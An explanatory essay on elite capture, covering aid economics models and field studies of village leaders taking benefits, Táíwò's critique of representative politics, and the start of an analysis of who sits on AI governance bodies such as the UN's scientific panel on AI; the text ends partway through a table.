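# Elite capture: from development aid to AI governance and benefit-sharing

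## What is elite capture, and how does it work?

Elite capture happens when the more powerful members or representatives of a group take a disproportionate share of benefits or influence that should reach the whole group. The benefit can be cash, a well, or a place on a committee. Development economists used the term to explain why aid to poor villages so often enriched the villagers who already had the most land, schooling or connections. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò later extended it to political movements and ideas. Critics of how governments and companies handle artificial intelligence more often write about "regulatory capture" or "corporate capture", which are related but different complaints.

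Much of the theory goes back to Jean-Philippe Platteau, an economist at the University of Namur in Belgium. His research "in many ways set the tone" when aid donors began using the concept, according to *Capturing the Elite in Marine Conservation in Northeast Kalimantan*, a study of conservation projects in Indonesia.

### Capture, theft and control

Definitions of elite capture differ most in how they treat stealing. Platteau (2003), in *Community-Based Development in the Context of Within Group Heterogeneity*, borrows his wording from the economist Pranab Bardhan, who wrote of local elites receiving "a disproportionate share of spending on public goods". This wording leaves open whether the elites broke any law. PIDE's survey of the term, *Understanding Elite Capture*, includes both appropriating resources for private gain and bending development to the elites' own priorities. For example,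 a village head who gets a new road routed past his own fields has captured a benefit without taking any money. In *Elite Capture Through Information Distortion*, a later theoretical paper, elites need not steal either. They propose the project they prefer to a donor who knows little about what the poor need. Surprisingly, a better-informed donor can make this worse in the model.

Some definitions go further and exclude outright crimes such as embezzlement, the theft of money by the person entrusted with it. This distinction has a practical use. In *How Important Is Capture?*, a chapter of their World Bank research report *Localizing Development*, Mansuri and Rao use "corruption" narrowly, to mean theft, graft and bribes. They warn that local control of money may push elites from theft into ostensibly legal ways of taking it, so that measured corruption falls while the poor end up with less.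 Yet Platteau's own main case of elite capture, described below, involves falsified accounts and padded invoices. A wider definition, which counts fraud as one method of capture among several, fits the literature better.

Researchers call it elite control when elites are in charge, and elite capture only when those elites take more than their due. Lucas (2016), in *Elite Capture and Corruption in two Villages in Bengkulu Province, Sumatra*, found village officials who monopolised the planning of projects and profited from them, but also members of the elite who used the same control to benefit the broader community.

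In regulatory capture, an industry steers the regulator or policy that is supposed to govern it towards the industry's own interests. State capture is broader. R4D, a development organisation, contrasts it with bribery, in which someone gets around the existing rules; in state capture, members of the economic and political elite shape the rules themselves. R4D illustrates this with a palace chef who reportedly said his menus hardly varied because the same guests came to dinner under each new president. In *State Capture in Africa*, Cheeseman (2026) applies the term to elite networks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Elite capture, by contrast, can happen within a single village association, without anyone changing the rules.

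### Aid that villagers run themselves

Economists have studied elite capture most closely in community-driven development, aid that lets local communities choose and manage the projects it pays for. The case for it rests largely on information. Villagers know who among them is poor, they can watch one another, and they will probably work harder on a project they picked. The risk is that a local elite will capture the money more easily than a distant ministry would. Platteau frames the question as a trade-off between these advantages and that risk.

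Donors had tried something similar before. The Ford Foundation and American aid programmes promoted community development in the 1950s, in as many as sixty countries by 1960, and then gave it up. One of its main problems was that it could not counter the vested interests of local elites. The approach came back in the 1990s on a much larger scale. World Bank lending for community-driven development rose from $325 million in 1996 to a conservatively estimated $2 billion in 2003, according to figures from Mansuri and Rao cited in *Monitoring Elite Capture in Community-Driven Development* (Platteau, 2004). The World Bank (2012) put its spending on local participatory projects of all kinds, a broader category, at $85 billion over ten years. Platteau thought the evidence did not justify such rapid growth, because few projects had been seriously evaluated and charities almost never published the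 evaluations they did carry out.

Speed also shaped who got the money. An agency in a hurry asks villagers to form an association and elect a leader, and they choose whoever is already prominent. The agency then trains that person, gives him resources and hears about the village mostly from him. *Is Cheap Aid Money for Participatory Development Desirable for the Poor?* (Platteau and Gaspart, 2007) reports that in some World Bank projects a headman or schoolteacher had chosen the project before any community meeting. Townspeople also sought aid money. In Benin, the number of local charities grew into the thousands within a short period, and one newspaper described many of them as empty shells set up to attract aid.

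### The schoolteacher's association

*The Risk of Resource Misappropriation in Community-Driven Development* (Platteau and Gaspart, 2003) describes at length the case behind Platteau's theory. At the end of the twentieth century, a Western European charity formed a partnership with a federation of peasant unions in an unnamed country in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The federation's founder was a young and energetic schoolteacher, the son of a local chief.

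The charity had noticed that the association had vague objectives, no internal rules and a habit of treating several aid agencies at once as ready sources of money. So it spent two years on organisation and training before it released any money for investment. After that, the association could choose its own projects within set budgets, and a special committee drew up and enforced the spending rules.

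Two of the association's field organisers and its accountant helped the charity discover that the leader had nonetheless falsified accounts and inflated invoices, and that contractors had used poor materials. The charity had been paying the leader a comfortable salary throughout. It asked the local committee to punish him, but the committee did nothing, and the general assembly re-elected him. Members accused the two organisers of jealousy, and the accountant lost his job. When the charity cut off support and took back the leader's jeep and scooters, members complained that it had humiliated him. At a conciliation meeting called by the provincial high commissioner, the leader openly admitted using a significant part of the money for himself and expressed no regret. He felt entitled to a large share because he had built the organisation, and he regarded the charity's interference as neo-colonial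 pressure.

The members said they sided with him because everybody around him had gained, and a leader could be expected to gain more. Without him there would have been no association, and so no aid. They compared their situation with what it had been before the project, whereas the charity compared it with what the project had promised. By the members' comparison, even a small benefit was an improvement, and the man who had brought it deserved thanks.

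Platteau also suggests that villagers in such cases may stay silent because they fear their patron. They deal with him in many matters throughout their lives, but with the charity for only a few years, and he can punish them in many ways after the foreigners leave. An outsider will struggle to tell sincere approval from caution, because villagers would vote the same way in either case.

The approval, if sincere, is a problem for the concept of elite capture. Shapland, van Paassen and Almekinders argue in *How the elite capture critique is used to legitimise top-down control* that researchers and aid staff use the charge of elite capture to justify keeping control of the money, while participants see many of the alleged cases as unproblematic. That criticism has some force in the Sahel case but does not settle it, because the money was for poor villagers, who had little chance to bargain over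 what he kept. This is one anonymous case, told by economists who had worked with such agencies and say they went through several like it. Platteau admits that he generalises from one particular sort of experience.

### Why the villagers' veto is worth so little

In Platteau's account, money passes from the ultimate funders, who are taxpayers or charity donors, to an aid agency, then to a local leader, and finally to the grassroots, the villagers it is supposed to help. The agency wants the villagers to have the money, but it does not deal with them directly and cannot see how the leader divides it. It can ask them whether he represents them, and it pays nothing until they say yes.

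This gives the villagers a veto. The leader proposes a division, and if they refuse it, the agency withholds the funds and nobody gets anything. Economists call this an ultimatum game. Suppose 100 is on offer and the leader proposes to pass on 5. Villagers who care only about their own income will accept, because 5 is more than nothing. In theory, a leader who knows this will keep almost everything, and an agency that understood the game would refuse to pay. In Platteau and Gaspart's view, agencies that pay anyway have underestimated the leader's hold on the group, overestimated his generosity, or stopped caring who receives the money as long as they disburse it.

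The natural remedy is sequential disbursement, in which the agency pays in instalments and releases each one only if it has found no fraud in the use of the previous one. This also fails if all the players are purely selfish. Once the leader has the final instalment, nobody can punish him by withholding another, so he takes all of it. The agency foresees this and cancels that instalment. The one before it then becomes the final one, and the leader would take all of that too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier instalment, so for any fixed number of instalments, the agency doesn't send even the first.

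An endless series of payments would avoid the trap, but aid projects have to end because they aim to make villages self-supporting, and a project with no fixed end would reward a village for doing badly. Making dishonest leaders pay the money back would also work, but in most poor countries no one can enforce repayment at reasonable cost.

Platteau and Gaspart avoid this problem by dropping the assumption that everyone is purely calculating. They suppose that villagers hold a norm of fairness over time, under which a leader may not cut their share between one instalment and the next. He can still choose a small share for them at the start, but the agency may catch him after the first instalment, and the more he takes, the likelier that is. He therefore has a reason to leave the villagers something, and under the norm he must give them at least the same share of the second instalment. The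 agency can send the final payment knowing that part of it will reach them.

The instalments work only if the villagers are strong enough to hold the leader to his promise but too weak to negotiate what he promises. If they are weaker, he cheats them outright. If they are strong enough to bargain properly, they may not need the instalments. However, *The Paradox of Optimal Disciplining* (Bourguignon and Platteau, 2017) shows that when discipline inside a community improves, a donor may relax its own checks so much that fraud rises.

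The Sahel case offers some support for the idea that villagers can enforce a promise, since they did not feel cheated. It offers much less support for the norm of constant shares, which is an assumption. Platteau and Gaspart do not rely on that norm in their 2007 model. In one version, the villagers gain some leverage over the final payment by organising, because the leader depends on their cooperation in everyday life. In the other, the agency treats the final payment as a bonus for the leader and commits to paying him if it has found no fraud.

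### A worked example

The following is a simplification of Platteau and Gaspart's model. An agency has a budget of 100 and pays it in two instalments, T1 and T2. The leader keeps the same share x of each, as the norm requires. The agency detects the fraud with probability x, so that a leader who takes 30 per cent runs a 30 per cent risk, and detection cancels the second instalment. His expected take is

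x·T1 + (1 − x)·x·T2

The first term is what he skims from the first instalment, and the second is what he skims from the later one, multiplied by the chance that it arrives. His expected take is largest where the derivative, T1 + T2 − 2x·T2, equals zero. Because the two instalments add up to 100, this gives x = 100/(2·T2), capped at 1.

| Instalments | Share the leader keeps | Leader's expected take | Villagers' expected receipts |
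|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.00 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 40 and 60 | 0.83 | 41.7 | 8.3 |
| 20 and 80 | 0.625 | 31.3 | 18.8 |

With equal instalments, the leader takes everything he can reach and accepts that he will be detected. Holding back 80 gives him a reason to be patient, and his share drops to five eighths. The agency cannot hold back the full 100 because it would then have no conduct to judge. In every row, the two expected amounts add up to 50 because the agency, on average, keeps the other half of the budget by cancelling payments. Villagers share that loss with the leader, which gives them another reason not to report him.

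In the 2007 version of the full model, the probability of detection rises faster than the amount stolen, and the agency can raise it further by spending on supervision. One of Platteau and Gaspart's 2003 simulations uses the weakest detection they considered. The agency gives aid in the second period only 40 per cent of the weight it gives to immediate relief, and it can reuse only 40 per cent of any money it cancels. The poor receive about a third of the aid. When both percentages rise to 80 and detection becomes eight times as effective, the poor receive three quarters, but the leader still keeps a quarter. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from actual projects.

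### Hurry, sunk costs and rival donors

An impatient agency shifts money into the first instalment. It may want to relieve poverty at once, or it may need results to show its funders. Shifting the money weakens the agency's threat. In the table, moving 20 from the second payment to the first raises the leader's share from 0.625 to 0.83. The agency can spend more on monitoring to compensate, but that money comes out of the aid budget, and in the model the villagers still lose on balance.

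Funds that are hard to redirect have a similar effect in the 2003 model. Finding a new village, learning who is who and setting up a new association all cost money. An agency that can reuse little of what it cancels gains less by deferring payment, so it pays earlier and the leader keeps more. This result is less secure than the one about impatience, because Platteau and Gaspart reversed it in their 2007 model. There, an agency that can easily move its money elsewhere has less at stake in any one village, so it supervises less and holds back less, and the poor there do worse. The direction of the effect depends on how one models the agency, and neither paper tests it against data. The 2007 model also implies that cheaper aid money lowers the share reaching the poor.

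Competition between donors raises the leader's share in several ways. Agencies pay quickly for fear that a rival will take over the partnership. If a project fails, they have more trouble placing the money elsewhere because other agencies have already signed up the promising villages. A leader caught cheating by one agency can start again with another, so an agency that wants to keep him honest has to let him keep more. Platteau expects that where money is abundant and competition perfect, the villagers "will only get crumbs". Careless agencies make the problem worse because leaders prefer them, so careful agencies must loosen their conditions or lose their partners.

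If several leaders competed to bring in the same aid, villagers could hold out for the best offer. But a village has few such leaders, and they can easily collude, especially when the aid agency insists on dealing with a single association. If they are too hostile to collude, their feud may destroy the cooperation the project needs.

### The blacklist that nobody fills in

If leaders can cheat one donor and move on to another, donors could respond by telling each other whom they have caught. Platteau takes this idea from Avner Greif's work on medieval traders. Each agency funds a leader only if he is not known to have cheated another agency, and each reports any fraud it finds. A leader who steals from one agency therefore loses all future donors. If everyone expects everyone else to follow the rule, leaders do better by staying honest, and no agency gains by breaking the rule.

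The scheme works only if many scattered and very different organisations share information perfectly. It also requires leaders to care about their future with donors, and some do not. Platteau and Gaspart knew of one man who embezzled almost the entire budget of a village project, was found out, and invested the money in a political career that gave him a steady income.

The harder problem is getting agencies to report fraud at all. By the time an agency discovers a fraud, its money is gone, so the benefit of reporting goes to other agencies, which will avoid the culprit. Reporting takes effort and can also hurt the agency, because taxpayers and private donors tend to see embezzlement as proof of incompetence and give their money to someone else. If its rivals keep quiet, an agency that reports looks like the only one being defrauded. Although all agencies would gain from a complete list,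 each does better by leaving its own cases off it. A central registry does not change this unless it can recover stolen money for the agencies that report, which Platteau thinks is unlikely across such distances.

He proposes changing what funders reward. They could rate agencies on procedures such as whether they pay in instalments, how they monitor, and how long they stay. If an agency reported a fraud itself, funders would then treat the report as evidence that its monitoring works. Governments and the European institutions could make this change fairly easily. Private donors would find it harder because they are so numerous and scattered, and because fundraising appeals have led them to expect success.

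## When do elites take more, and how much do they take?

Platteau's schoolteacher could keep a large share because aid reached the village only through him. Elected officials have less power to do this because voters can replace them, yet elected governments also favour the rich. Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee built an influential model to explain why.

### Votes, information and campaign money

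In *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, Bardhan and Mookherjee (2000) imagine two parties competing for the votes of the poor, the middle class and the rich. In each class, informed voters lean towards the party whose policy would leave them better off, while uninformed voters lean towards the party that spends more on its campaign. Only the rich have a lobby, which offers each party campaign money in return for a policy closer to what the rich want.

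A party that wants to win has two reasons to please the rich. More of them are informed, so more of them will reward a policy they like, and they also pay for the campaign that sways everyone else. When the party weighs up a policy, the welfare of each poor voter has the weight a_p, and the welfare of each rich voter has the weight

a_r + l·x·G

Here a is the informed share of a class, l is the share of the rich who fund the lobby, and G is the party's chance of winning, which matters because a lobby gains little by influencing a party that will lose. The remaining term, x, is the effectiveness of campaign money:

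x = h(1 − informed share of all voters)

where h is the power of campaign spending over an uninformed voter. If everyone is informed, x is zero and all voters count equally.

Suppose that 50 per cent of voters are poor, 40 per cent are middle class and 10 per cent are rich, and that 20, 50 and 90 per cent of these groups, respectively, are informed. The informed share of all voters is then 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.39. With h = 1, x is 0.61. If half the rich fund the lobby and the party has an even chance of winning, a rich voter's weight is 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.61 × 0.5, or about 1.05. A poor voter's weight is 0.2, so a rich voter counts about 5.3 times as much. Together, the rich have slightly more weight than the poor, who are five times as numerous.

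These values are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the example | Poor voter's weight | Rich voter's weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.05 | 5.3 |
| Nobody funds the lobby | 0.20 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| All the rich fund the lobby | 0.20 | 1.21 | 6.0 |
| The party has a 90 per cent chance of winning | 0.20 | 1.17 | 5.9 |
| Half the poor are informed | 0.50 | 1.02 | 2.0 |

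Most of the gap comes from differences in information. Abolishing the lobby changes little, but informing more of the poor raises their weight and leaves fewer voters for campaign money to sway. The weights apply to welfare rather than money, so a party may still spend on the poor if a dollar matters much more to them.

### Is local government easier to capture?

Many people assume that elites capture local governments more easily than national ones. The idea goes back to the *Federalist Papers* of 1787, and it is an argument against giving aid or welfare money to local councils. In one model, the rich capture both levels equally if all districts are identical and swing together, and if voters are equally well informed and the rich equally well organised at both levels. If these conditions are relaxed, capture can be greater at either level.

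People usually assume that elites capture local governments more easily than national ones, and two differences support this. The media may inform voters better about national politics, and the rich of a whole country are harder to organise than the rich of one town. The effect of party loyalty is less predictable. If districts are alike but each has its own random swings, local elections are less certain than national ones, so the lobby has less reason to invest in the leading local party. But if each party has its own strongholds, local races are lopsided while the national race is close, and local capture is worse.

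Local inequality complicates the comparison further. Bardhan and Mookherjee assume that a poor person who joins the middle class gains at least as much political awareness as a middle-class person who becomes rich. The invented figures above do not satisfy this assumption, but where it holds, a more unequal district has more uninformed voters. A party in a local election spends its money in that district, while a national party can send all its money to the most unequal districts, where it sways the most people. The lobby therefore buys more influence with each dollar given to the national party, and national capture matches that of the most captured district. More realistically, each extra dollar spent in one place sways fewer voters than the last, so the party spreads its money and national capture lies between the levels in the most and least captured districts. Decentralisation then increases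 capture in unequal districts and reduces it in equal ones.

Theory alone therefore cannot show which level is safer. In *Relative Capture of Local and Central Governments*, a longer version of the paper, Bardhan and Mookherjee (2002) conclude that researchers have to find out case by case.

Inequality helps to explain why capture varies so much between places. Studies from places where land is scarce have linked unequal landholding to capture. In *Employing the Elite Capture Critique to Legitimize Top-Down Control of Development Resources*, Shapland, van Paassen and Almekinders argue that in dryland West Africa labour is scarcer than land, so a family cannot secure its position by buying up fields. They cite a study of 177 Senegalese villages with Gini coefficients of only 0.14 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 means complete equality. But villagers with similar incomes can have very different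 amounts of power. In eastern Sierra Leone, families that arrived after the founders had divided up the land count as "strangers", sometimes for generations, and normally cannot provide a chief.

### Benefits in exchange for votes

Politicians can also distort spending through clientelism, in which they give benefits to poor or disadvantaged people to secure their votes. *Political Clientelism and Capture* (Bardhan and Mookherjee, 2011) distinguishes this from elite capture. A captured council might build a road to a landowner's estate, while a clientelist one might give latrines to the poor families who support it and neglect the school. A researcher who counted only the benefits that reached the poor would record the clientelist council as a success, even though it gave other poor families nothing and left all poor families with a worse school.

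Exchanging benefits for votes works only if politicians can tell how people voted. Until 1971, officials in India counted ballots at each polling station, which allowed politicians to check whether a village had voted as agreed. Elsewhere, party workers watch who wears a badge or attends a rally. In a survey of 1,920 Argentine voters by Stokes (2005), which Bardhan and Mookherjee summarise, 12 per cent of low-income respondents said they had received goods from a party during a recent campaign. About a fifth of those admitted that the goods had affected their vote.

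Clientelism and capture can occur together. Bought votes keep an incumbent in power, and in the 2000 model the lobby gives more of its money to a party that is more likely to win.

### Money that leaves the country

National capture is hard to measure by counting known cases. Ismail (2025) compared countries using ratings of their democracy and institutions, and case studies of captured leaders, which are closer to state capture. Capture tends to run through private relationships and stay hidden where institutions are weak, and people struggle to expose or resist it where democracy is weak. A country with few scandals may therefore have more capture than one with many.

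In *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022) matched quarterly World Bank aid payments with quarterly foreign bank deposits from 1990 to 2010. They separated 17 havens known for secrecy, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, from 28 other financial centres, such as Germany and France. Their main sample was the 22 countries where World Bank aid averaged at least 2 per cent of GDP a year: Afghanistan, Armenia, Burkina Faso, Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, Guyana, the Kyrgyz Republic, Madagascar, Malawi, Mali, Mauritania, Mozambique, Niger, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia.

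When one of these countries received aid worth 1 per cent of its GDP, its deposits in havens grew by about 3.4 per cent more than usual in the same quarter. Its deposits in other centres showed no significant change. Because haven deposits averaged about 2.2 per cent of GDP, the increase comes to 0.075 per cent of GDP, a leakage rate of 7.5 cents for each dollar of aid. The standard error implies a range of very roughly 2 to 13 cents.

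Leakage rose steeply with dependence on aid. In the seven countries where World Bank aid exceeded 3 per cent of GDP, estimated leakage was about 15 per cent. When the researchers widened the sample to the 46 countries where aid exceeded 1 per cent of GDP, the estimate fell to about 4 per cent, and they could not rule out zero. The 7.5 per cent estimate comes from 22 countries that received only about a tenth of the World Bank's payments, so it is not an estimate for aid in general.

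The statistics do not identify the depositors, who are almost certainly rich but could be contractors moving honest earnings abroad. The timing fits theft, since deposits jumped in the quarter of the payment and showed no unusual change in the four quarters before or after. The jump was also larger for projects that the World Bank later rated unsatisfactory. It was smaller where local firms won more of the contracts, whereas it would have been larger there if the deposits were honest contractors' earnings. These differences also fit theft, but they were generally not statistically significant.

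The true leakage may well be higher, because the estimate excludes money that elites spent on houses or luxuries or held through shell companies. Leaked records such as the Panama Papers suggest that some money does go through shell companies. In those records, aid worth 1 per cent of GDP came with a 1.1 per cent rise in the number of offshore companies linked to the country. Still, an earlier study using similar methods found that in badly governed countries, 15 per cent of oil income leaked to havens. Andersen and colleagues suggest that aid may leak less because donors monitor it.

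### Benefits inside the village

Capture by village leaders looks different because many of them are barely richer than their neighbours. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) surveyed 3,998 households in 400 Indonesian villages and compared how often leaders and their relatives received welfare with how often other families with the same consumption did. Families of formal leaders, those in government posts, were about 8 percentage points more likely to have free health insurance, 5 points more likely to have received a cash transfer and 3 points more likely to get subsidised rice. Families of informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were 6 to 7 points less likely to get each of these. An earlier version of the paper (Alatas and colleagues, 2013) found that formal leaders gained their advantage when benefits were handed out, rather than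 when the lists of recipients were drawn up.

The team also ran an experiment on a fourth programme, which paid poor families who met certain health and schooling conditions. In half the villages, the government chose recipients using a formula that estimates poverty from a household's possessions and composition. In the other half, villagers ranked households by poverty at a meeting, which was either open to everyone or limited to five to eight invited leaders. The researchers found no elite capture under any method, even when only leaders attended. The programme reached only about 12 per cent of households, so a village leader may find it hard to pass for one of the very poorest.

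The formal leaders' advantage did far less harm than mistakes about who was poor. The researchers simulated each programme's effect on welfare, giving more weight to money that reached poorer people, and expressed the result as a share of what perfect targeting would achieve. Removing the leaders' advantage raised that share by about half a percentage point on average. Applying the poverty formula accurately to every household raised it by 7 to 17 percentage points, depending on the programme.

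This conclusion depends on how equal the villages were. As a rough check, Alatas and colleagues multiplied the elite's share of the population (0.15) by its relative advantage in getting benefits (0.08/0.42) and by the gap in consumption between elites and others (0.09). With capture, the average recipient was about 0.3 per cent better off than under a fair allocation. If leaders had been twice as rich as their neighbours, the same calculation would give nearly 3 per cent. The survey recorded only whether a family received a programme, so it would miss a leader who kept part of other families' rice.

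*Chief for a Day* (Voors, Turley and colleagues, 2018) looked for this more direct kind of taking through a field experiment in 56 villages around Sierra Leone's Gola rainforest, where a conservation charity was giving grants averaging $437. Most villages chose to build something, such as a latrine or a meeting place. A random draw then assigned management of each project either to the chief, the women's leader and the youth leader together, or to three heads of household whose names were drawn from a bag. Engineers later valued what they found without knowing which group had managed the project.

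In the chiefs' villages, the grant exceeded the value of the finished work by $60 on average. In the committees' villages, the gap was $63 to $81 larger, though the estimate was too noisy to show a real difference. The chiefs' groups had started 77 per cent of their projects within two years and finished about 53 per cent. The committees' rates were 23 to 30 percentage points lower. Part of the committees' gap therefore reflects projects that never started, which makes it a poor measure of theft. Chiefs asked for more of the grant in cash, which is easier to pocket, but this came to only 4 per cent of the money. In a survey, 71 per cent of villagers said a chief should take something for himself, and the average share they would allow was 9.3 per cent.

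The design probably favoured the chiefs. The other two leaders may have monitored the chiefs, and drawing names from a bag is a poor way to choose a manager. The charity also delivered the first materials late to 58 per cent of the committees but only 23 per cent of the chiefs. Committees did worse where the chief had fewer potential challengers, so powerful chiefs may have sabotaged them, although nobody looked for direct evidence.

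### Excluding elites, working with them and informing everyone else

The Sierra Leone results count against simply cutting elites out. Chiefs can call on labour and authority that a new committee lacks, and they may obstruct the committee. Elected councils may do better than randomly chosen ones. Voors and colleagues cite an experiment in Afghanistan where elected councils may have improved local government, but their powers overlapped with those of customary leaders, which gave both an incentive to take what they could. Working through elites has a longer-term drawback, however, because each project a chief controls may strengthen his position.

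Another option is to keep the chief but persuade him to delegate. Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023), in *Skill versus Voice in Local Development*, tested this in Sierra Leone, where communities competed for infrastructure grants. By default, chiefs did not delegate to more skilled villagers, even though doing so would have helped. Casey and colleagues found that after a public nudge to delegate, results in the competition improved by one standard deviation on average, typically enough to lift a middling community above about five sixths of the others. Attempts to get more people to take part in decisions mostly failed. The trial measured how well communities competed, so it does not show that elites took less.

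*Elite capture or capture elites?* (Wong 2010) compared a solar-power scheme in Bangladesh that kept elites out of its decisions with a water project in Ghana that brought them onto its committee. Wong recommends using both approaches flexibly. For small projects in fairly equal villages, working with elites looks like the better default. But the Indonesian and Gola experiments took place where leaders were little or no richer than other people, so they give much less reason to expect this to work where a few families own most of the land.

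Informing the intended beneficiaries looks like the strongest remedy in Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, as the worked example showed. But Voors and colleagues describe the results of getting communities to monitor actual projects as disappointing or mixed. This may be because villagers can't act on information as freely as the model's voters, who can punish a party without repercussions. A villager who complains about the chief has to go on living near him. Information may help more if it tells families what they are due at the time benefits are handed out, since that was when Indonesian leaders gained their advantage. Outsiders may also underrate the checks that villages already have. In *NGOs, elite capture and community-driven development*, Arnall, Thomas and colleagues (2013) studied two projects in Mozambique and concluded that these checks were likely to work better than anything a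 charity introduced.

### The donors' share

Shapland and colleagues object that researchers blame village leaders while ignoring capture higher up the aid chain. They looked at the first 100 articles in a database search for "elite capture" and found that most concerned local elites in poorer countries, while charities and donors were rarely mentioned. They report that four out of five reviews of community-driven development concluded that elite capture was generally not a problem, and the fifth concluded that it depended on context.

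Shapland and colleagues also compare project budgets. In GoBifo, a project in Sierra Leone, 47 per cent of the money reached communities as grants. The rest went on running costs and social facilitation, which was meant to prevent elite capture. In Tuungane, a £30 million programme in the Democratic Republic of Congo, communities received 43 per cent. The programme found £21,251 of local misuse in about £13 million of grants, less than 0.2 per cent. When a research team later gave villages $1,000 each with much less supervision, 15 per cent went unaccounted for. They conclude that the charities captured 57 per cent of Tuungane's budget and local elites 15 per cent.

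This comparison is unfair to the charities. Running costs pay for engineers, transport and accounts, and they amount to capture only if an organisation takes more than the work requires. The two percentages are also shares of different totals. If 15 per cent of Tuungane's grants had gone missing, that would have been about 6 per cent of its whole budget. But the follow-up study supports the objection in another way, because about the same share of the money went missing in villages that had been through Tuungane as in villages that had not. The programme's costly work with communities did not make them better at looking after the next grant, whatever else it achieved.

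The charge of neglect is only partly right. Platteau blames hasty and careless donors for much of what local leaders take, and Andersen and colleagues study national elites rather than village ones. The Indonesian results also support a milder form of the objection, since the central government's poor data collection harmed the poor much more than village leaders did. But none of these studies measures what donors and their contractors keep. The offshore study could not have detected it. If aid to Tanzania pays a South African firm that banks in Switzerland, for example, the deposit counts as South Africa's, and South Africa is not in the sample.

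## Do elites capture the bodies and forums that govern AI?

Development economists mostly studied who received aid such as money, rice or latrines. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò is mainly concerned with influence over decisions, which is harder to measure. He explains how a committee can include members of a disadvantaged group and still hear nothing from most of that group. Critics of AI governance make similar complaints.

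### Who gets into the room

In *Whatever Happened to Identity Politics?*, Kang (2022) credits Táíwò's May 2020 *Boston Review* essay with helping him ask whether talk about social justice does anything for the poor. The essay draws on *Black Bourgeoisie* (1957) by the sociologist E. Franklin Frazier. Frazier argued that the Black middle class, speaking for all Black Americans in the segregated United States, mistook its own interests for theirs. He argued that it promoted Black-owned business as the route to progress for everyone, although such businesses were too small to help more than a few.

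Táíwò's *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, a second essay from 2020, opens with a phone call in which Helen, a freelance journalist, offered to give him a story she had been planning, because he is Black and she is not. But Táíwò was a university professor whose parents had entered the United States under rules that favoured skilled workers, and neither he nor Helen had lived in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He writes that if he had grown up in one, they probably would not have been on the phone together.

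Táíwò argues that people reach newsrooms, conference rooms and bargaining tables through earlier advantages, such as schooling or a visa, and that these advantages make them unlike the people they are then asked to represent. By his figures, about 112,000 Nigerian-Americans hold advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day.

Elite capture can happen without anyone having bad motives. The Raven's *Power to the People*, a review of Táíwò's 2022 book *Elite Capture*, describes how incentives produce it. Elites control resources and institutions, so people who want to advance do what those institutions reward, whether or not any elite planned it. Capture in this sense results from how the system works, so exposing a conspiracy would not end it.

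Táíwò criticises deference politics, the practice of handing authority to whoever in the room belongs to a marginalised group. He accepts that marginalised people are better placed to know some things, and that deferring to them is often an improvement on what came before. But he objects that the practice doesn't question who got into the room, and that it lets everyone else avoid responsibility by leaving the hard decisions to the person they defer to.

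His alternative, constructive politics, means building new institutions and judging them by results. His example is Flint, Michigan, which changed its water supply in 2014. The emergency manager who oversaw the change was Black, like many of the residents. Residents soon noticed discoloured, foul-smelling water, but the state's environmental agency insisted it was safe and later left two contaminated samples out of a report. Residents found scientists with laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and proved the agency wrong. Their campaign eventually led to a $600 million settlement.

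Reviewers on the left attacked the book's premise. Jacobin's *Did Elites Really Take Over Identity Politics?* (2022) asks whether identity politics belonged to elites from the start, which would leave them nothing to capture. Damage's *"Uncaptured" Identity Politics is No Substitute for a Politics of Class* criticises the book for digressing at length on video games while naming only two contemporary critics of identity politics. Táíwò partly answers Jacobin's question by tracing the term to the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminist lesbians in Boston who used it in 1977 to mean political organising by oppressed people. But the Collective's members included intellectuals, so this history doesn't settle the question. His argument about selection holds either way, because it applies to any unequal group that sends a few members to places where powerful people make decisions.

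The constructive alternative is harder to defend. Flint's residents shared an urgent problem that a laboratory could measure, and few political questions involve such a problem. A new institution also has its own founders and gatekeepers, who can capture it. In Platteau's Sahel case, a schoolteacher built a new organisation for poor villagers, then used it to take their money.

### Three different complaints

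Critics of AI governance often fail to distinguish three complaints: that companies steer the agenda, that rich countries hold most of the seats, and that the delegates who speak for poorer countries or marginalised groups are an elite. Only the complaint about delegates closely matches Táíwò's argument about representatives. The other two concern outsiders, since a company that influences a regulation in its own favour is not part of the public it harms, and a rich country is not one of the poorer countries.

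The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Reserving seats for poorer countries would change the balance between states, but the new delegates might be as unlike their compatriots as the current ones are. Barring company employees would not correct the imbalance between states or make delegates more like their compatriots.

Few writers on AI seem to use the term "elite capture" or explicitly apply Táíwò's theory. For example, Chinasa writes of "corporate capture" in *A Lesson for the Global Majority on External AI Influence* when warning African governments not to let outside funders steer their AI research and policy. Táíwò lists technology corporations among the elites who are corrupting the production of knowledge, but his essay is not about AI. Applying his theory to the cases below is therefore an inference.

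### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to assess AI's risks, opportunities and impacts. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 members after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications, according to CADE's *UN chief submits list of experts for new global AI scientific panel*. Danish (2026) reports in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* that the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity rather than as government delegates.

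Rich and poor countries disagreed about that independence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. The North's position protects scientists from political pressure, but it also leaves poor countries with no formal way to choose who speaks from their experience.

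The sharpest criticism of the panel's membership comes from *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an Envoy article by a former staff member of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Readers can check the article's main claims against the UN's list, *Panel Members*, which gives one country and a short biography for each person.

| Claim in *Envoy* | What the UN's list shows |
|---|---|
| Members come from 40 countries | 37 countries; China, Germany and the United States have two members each |
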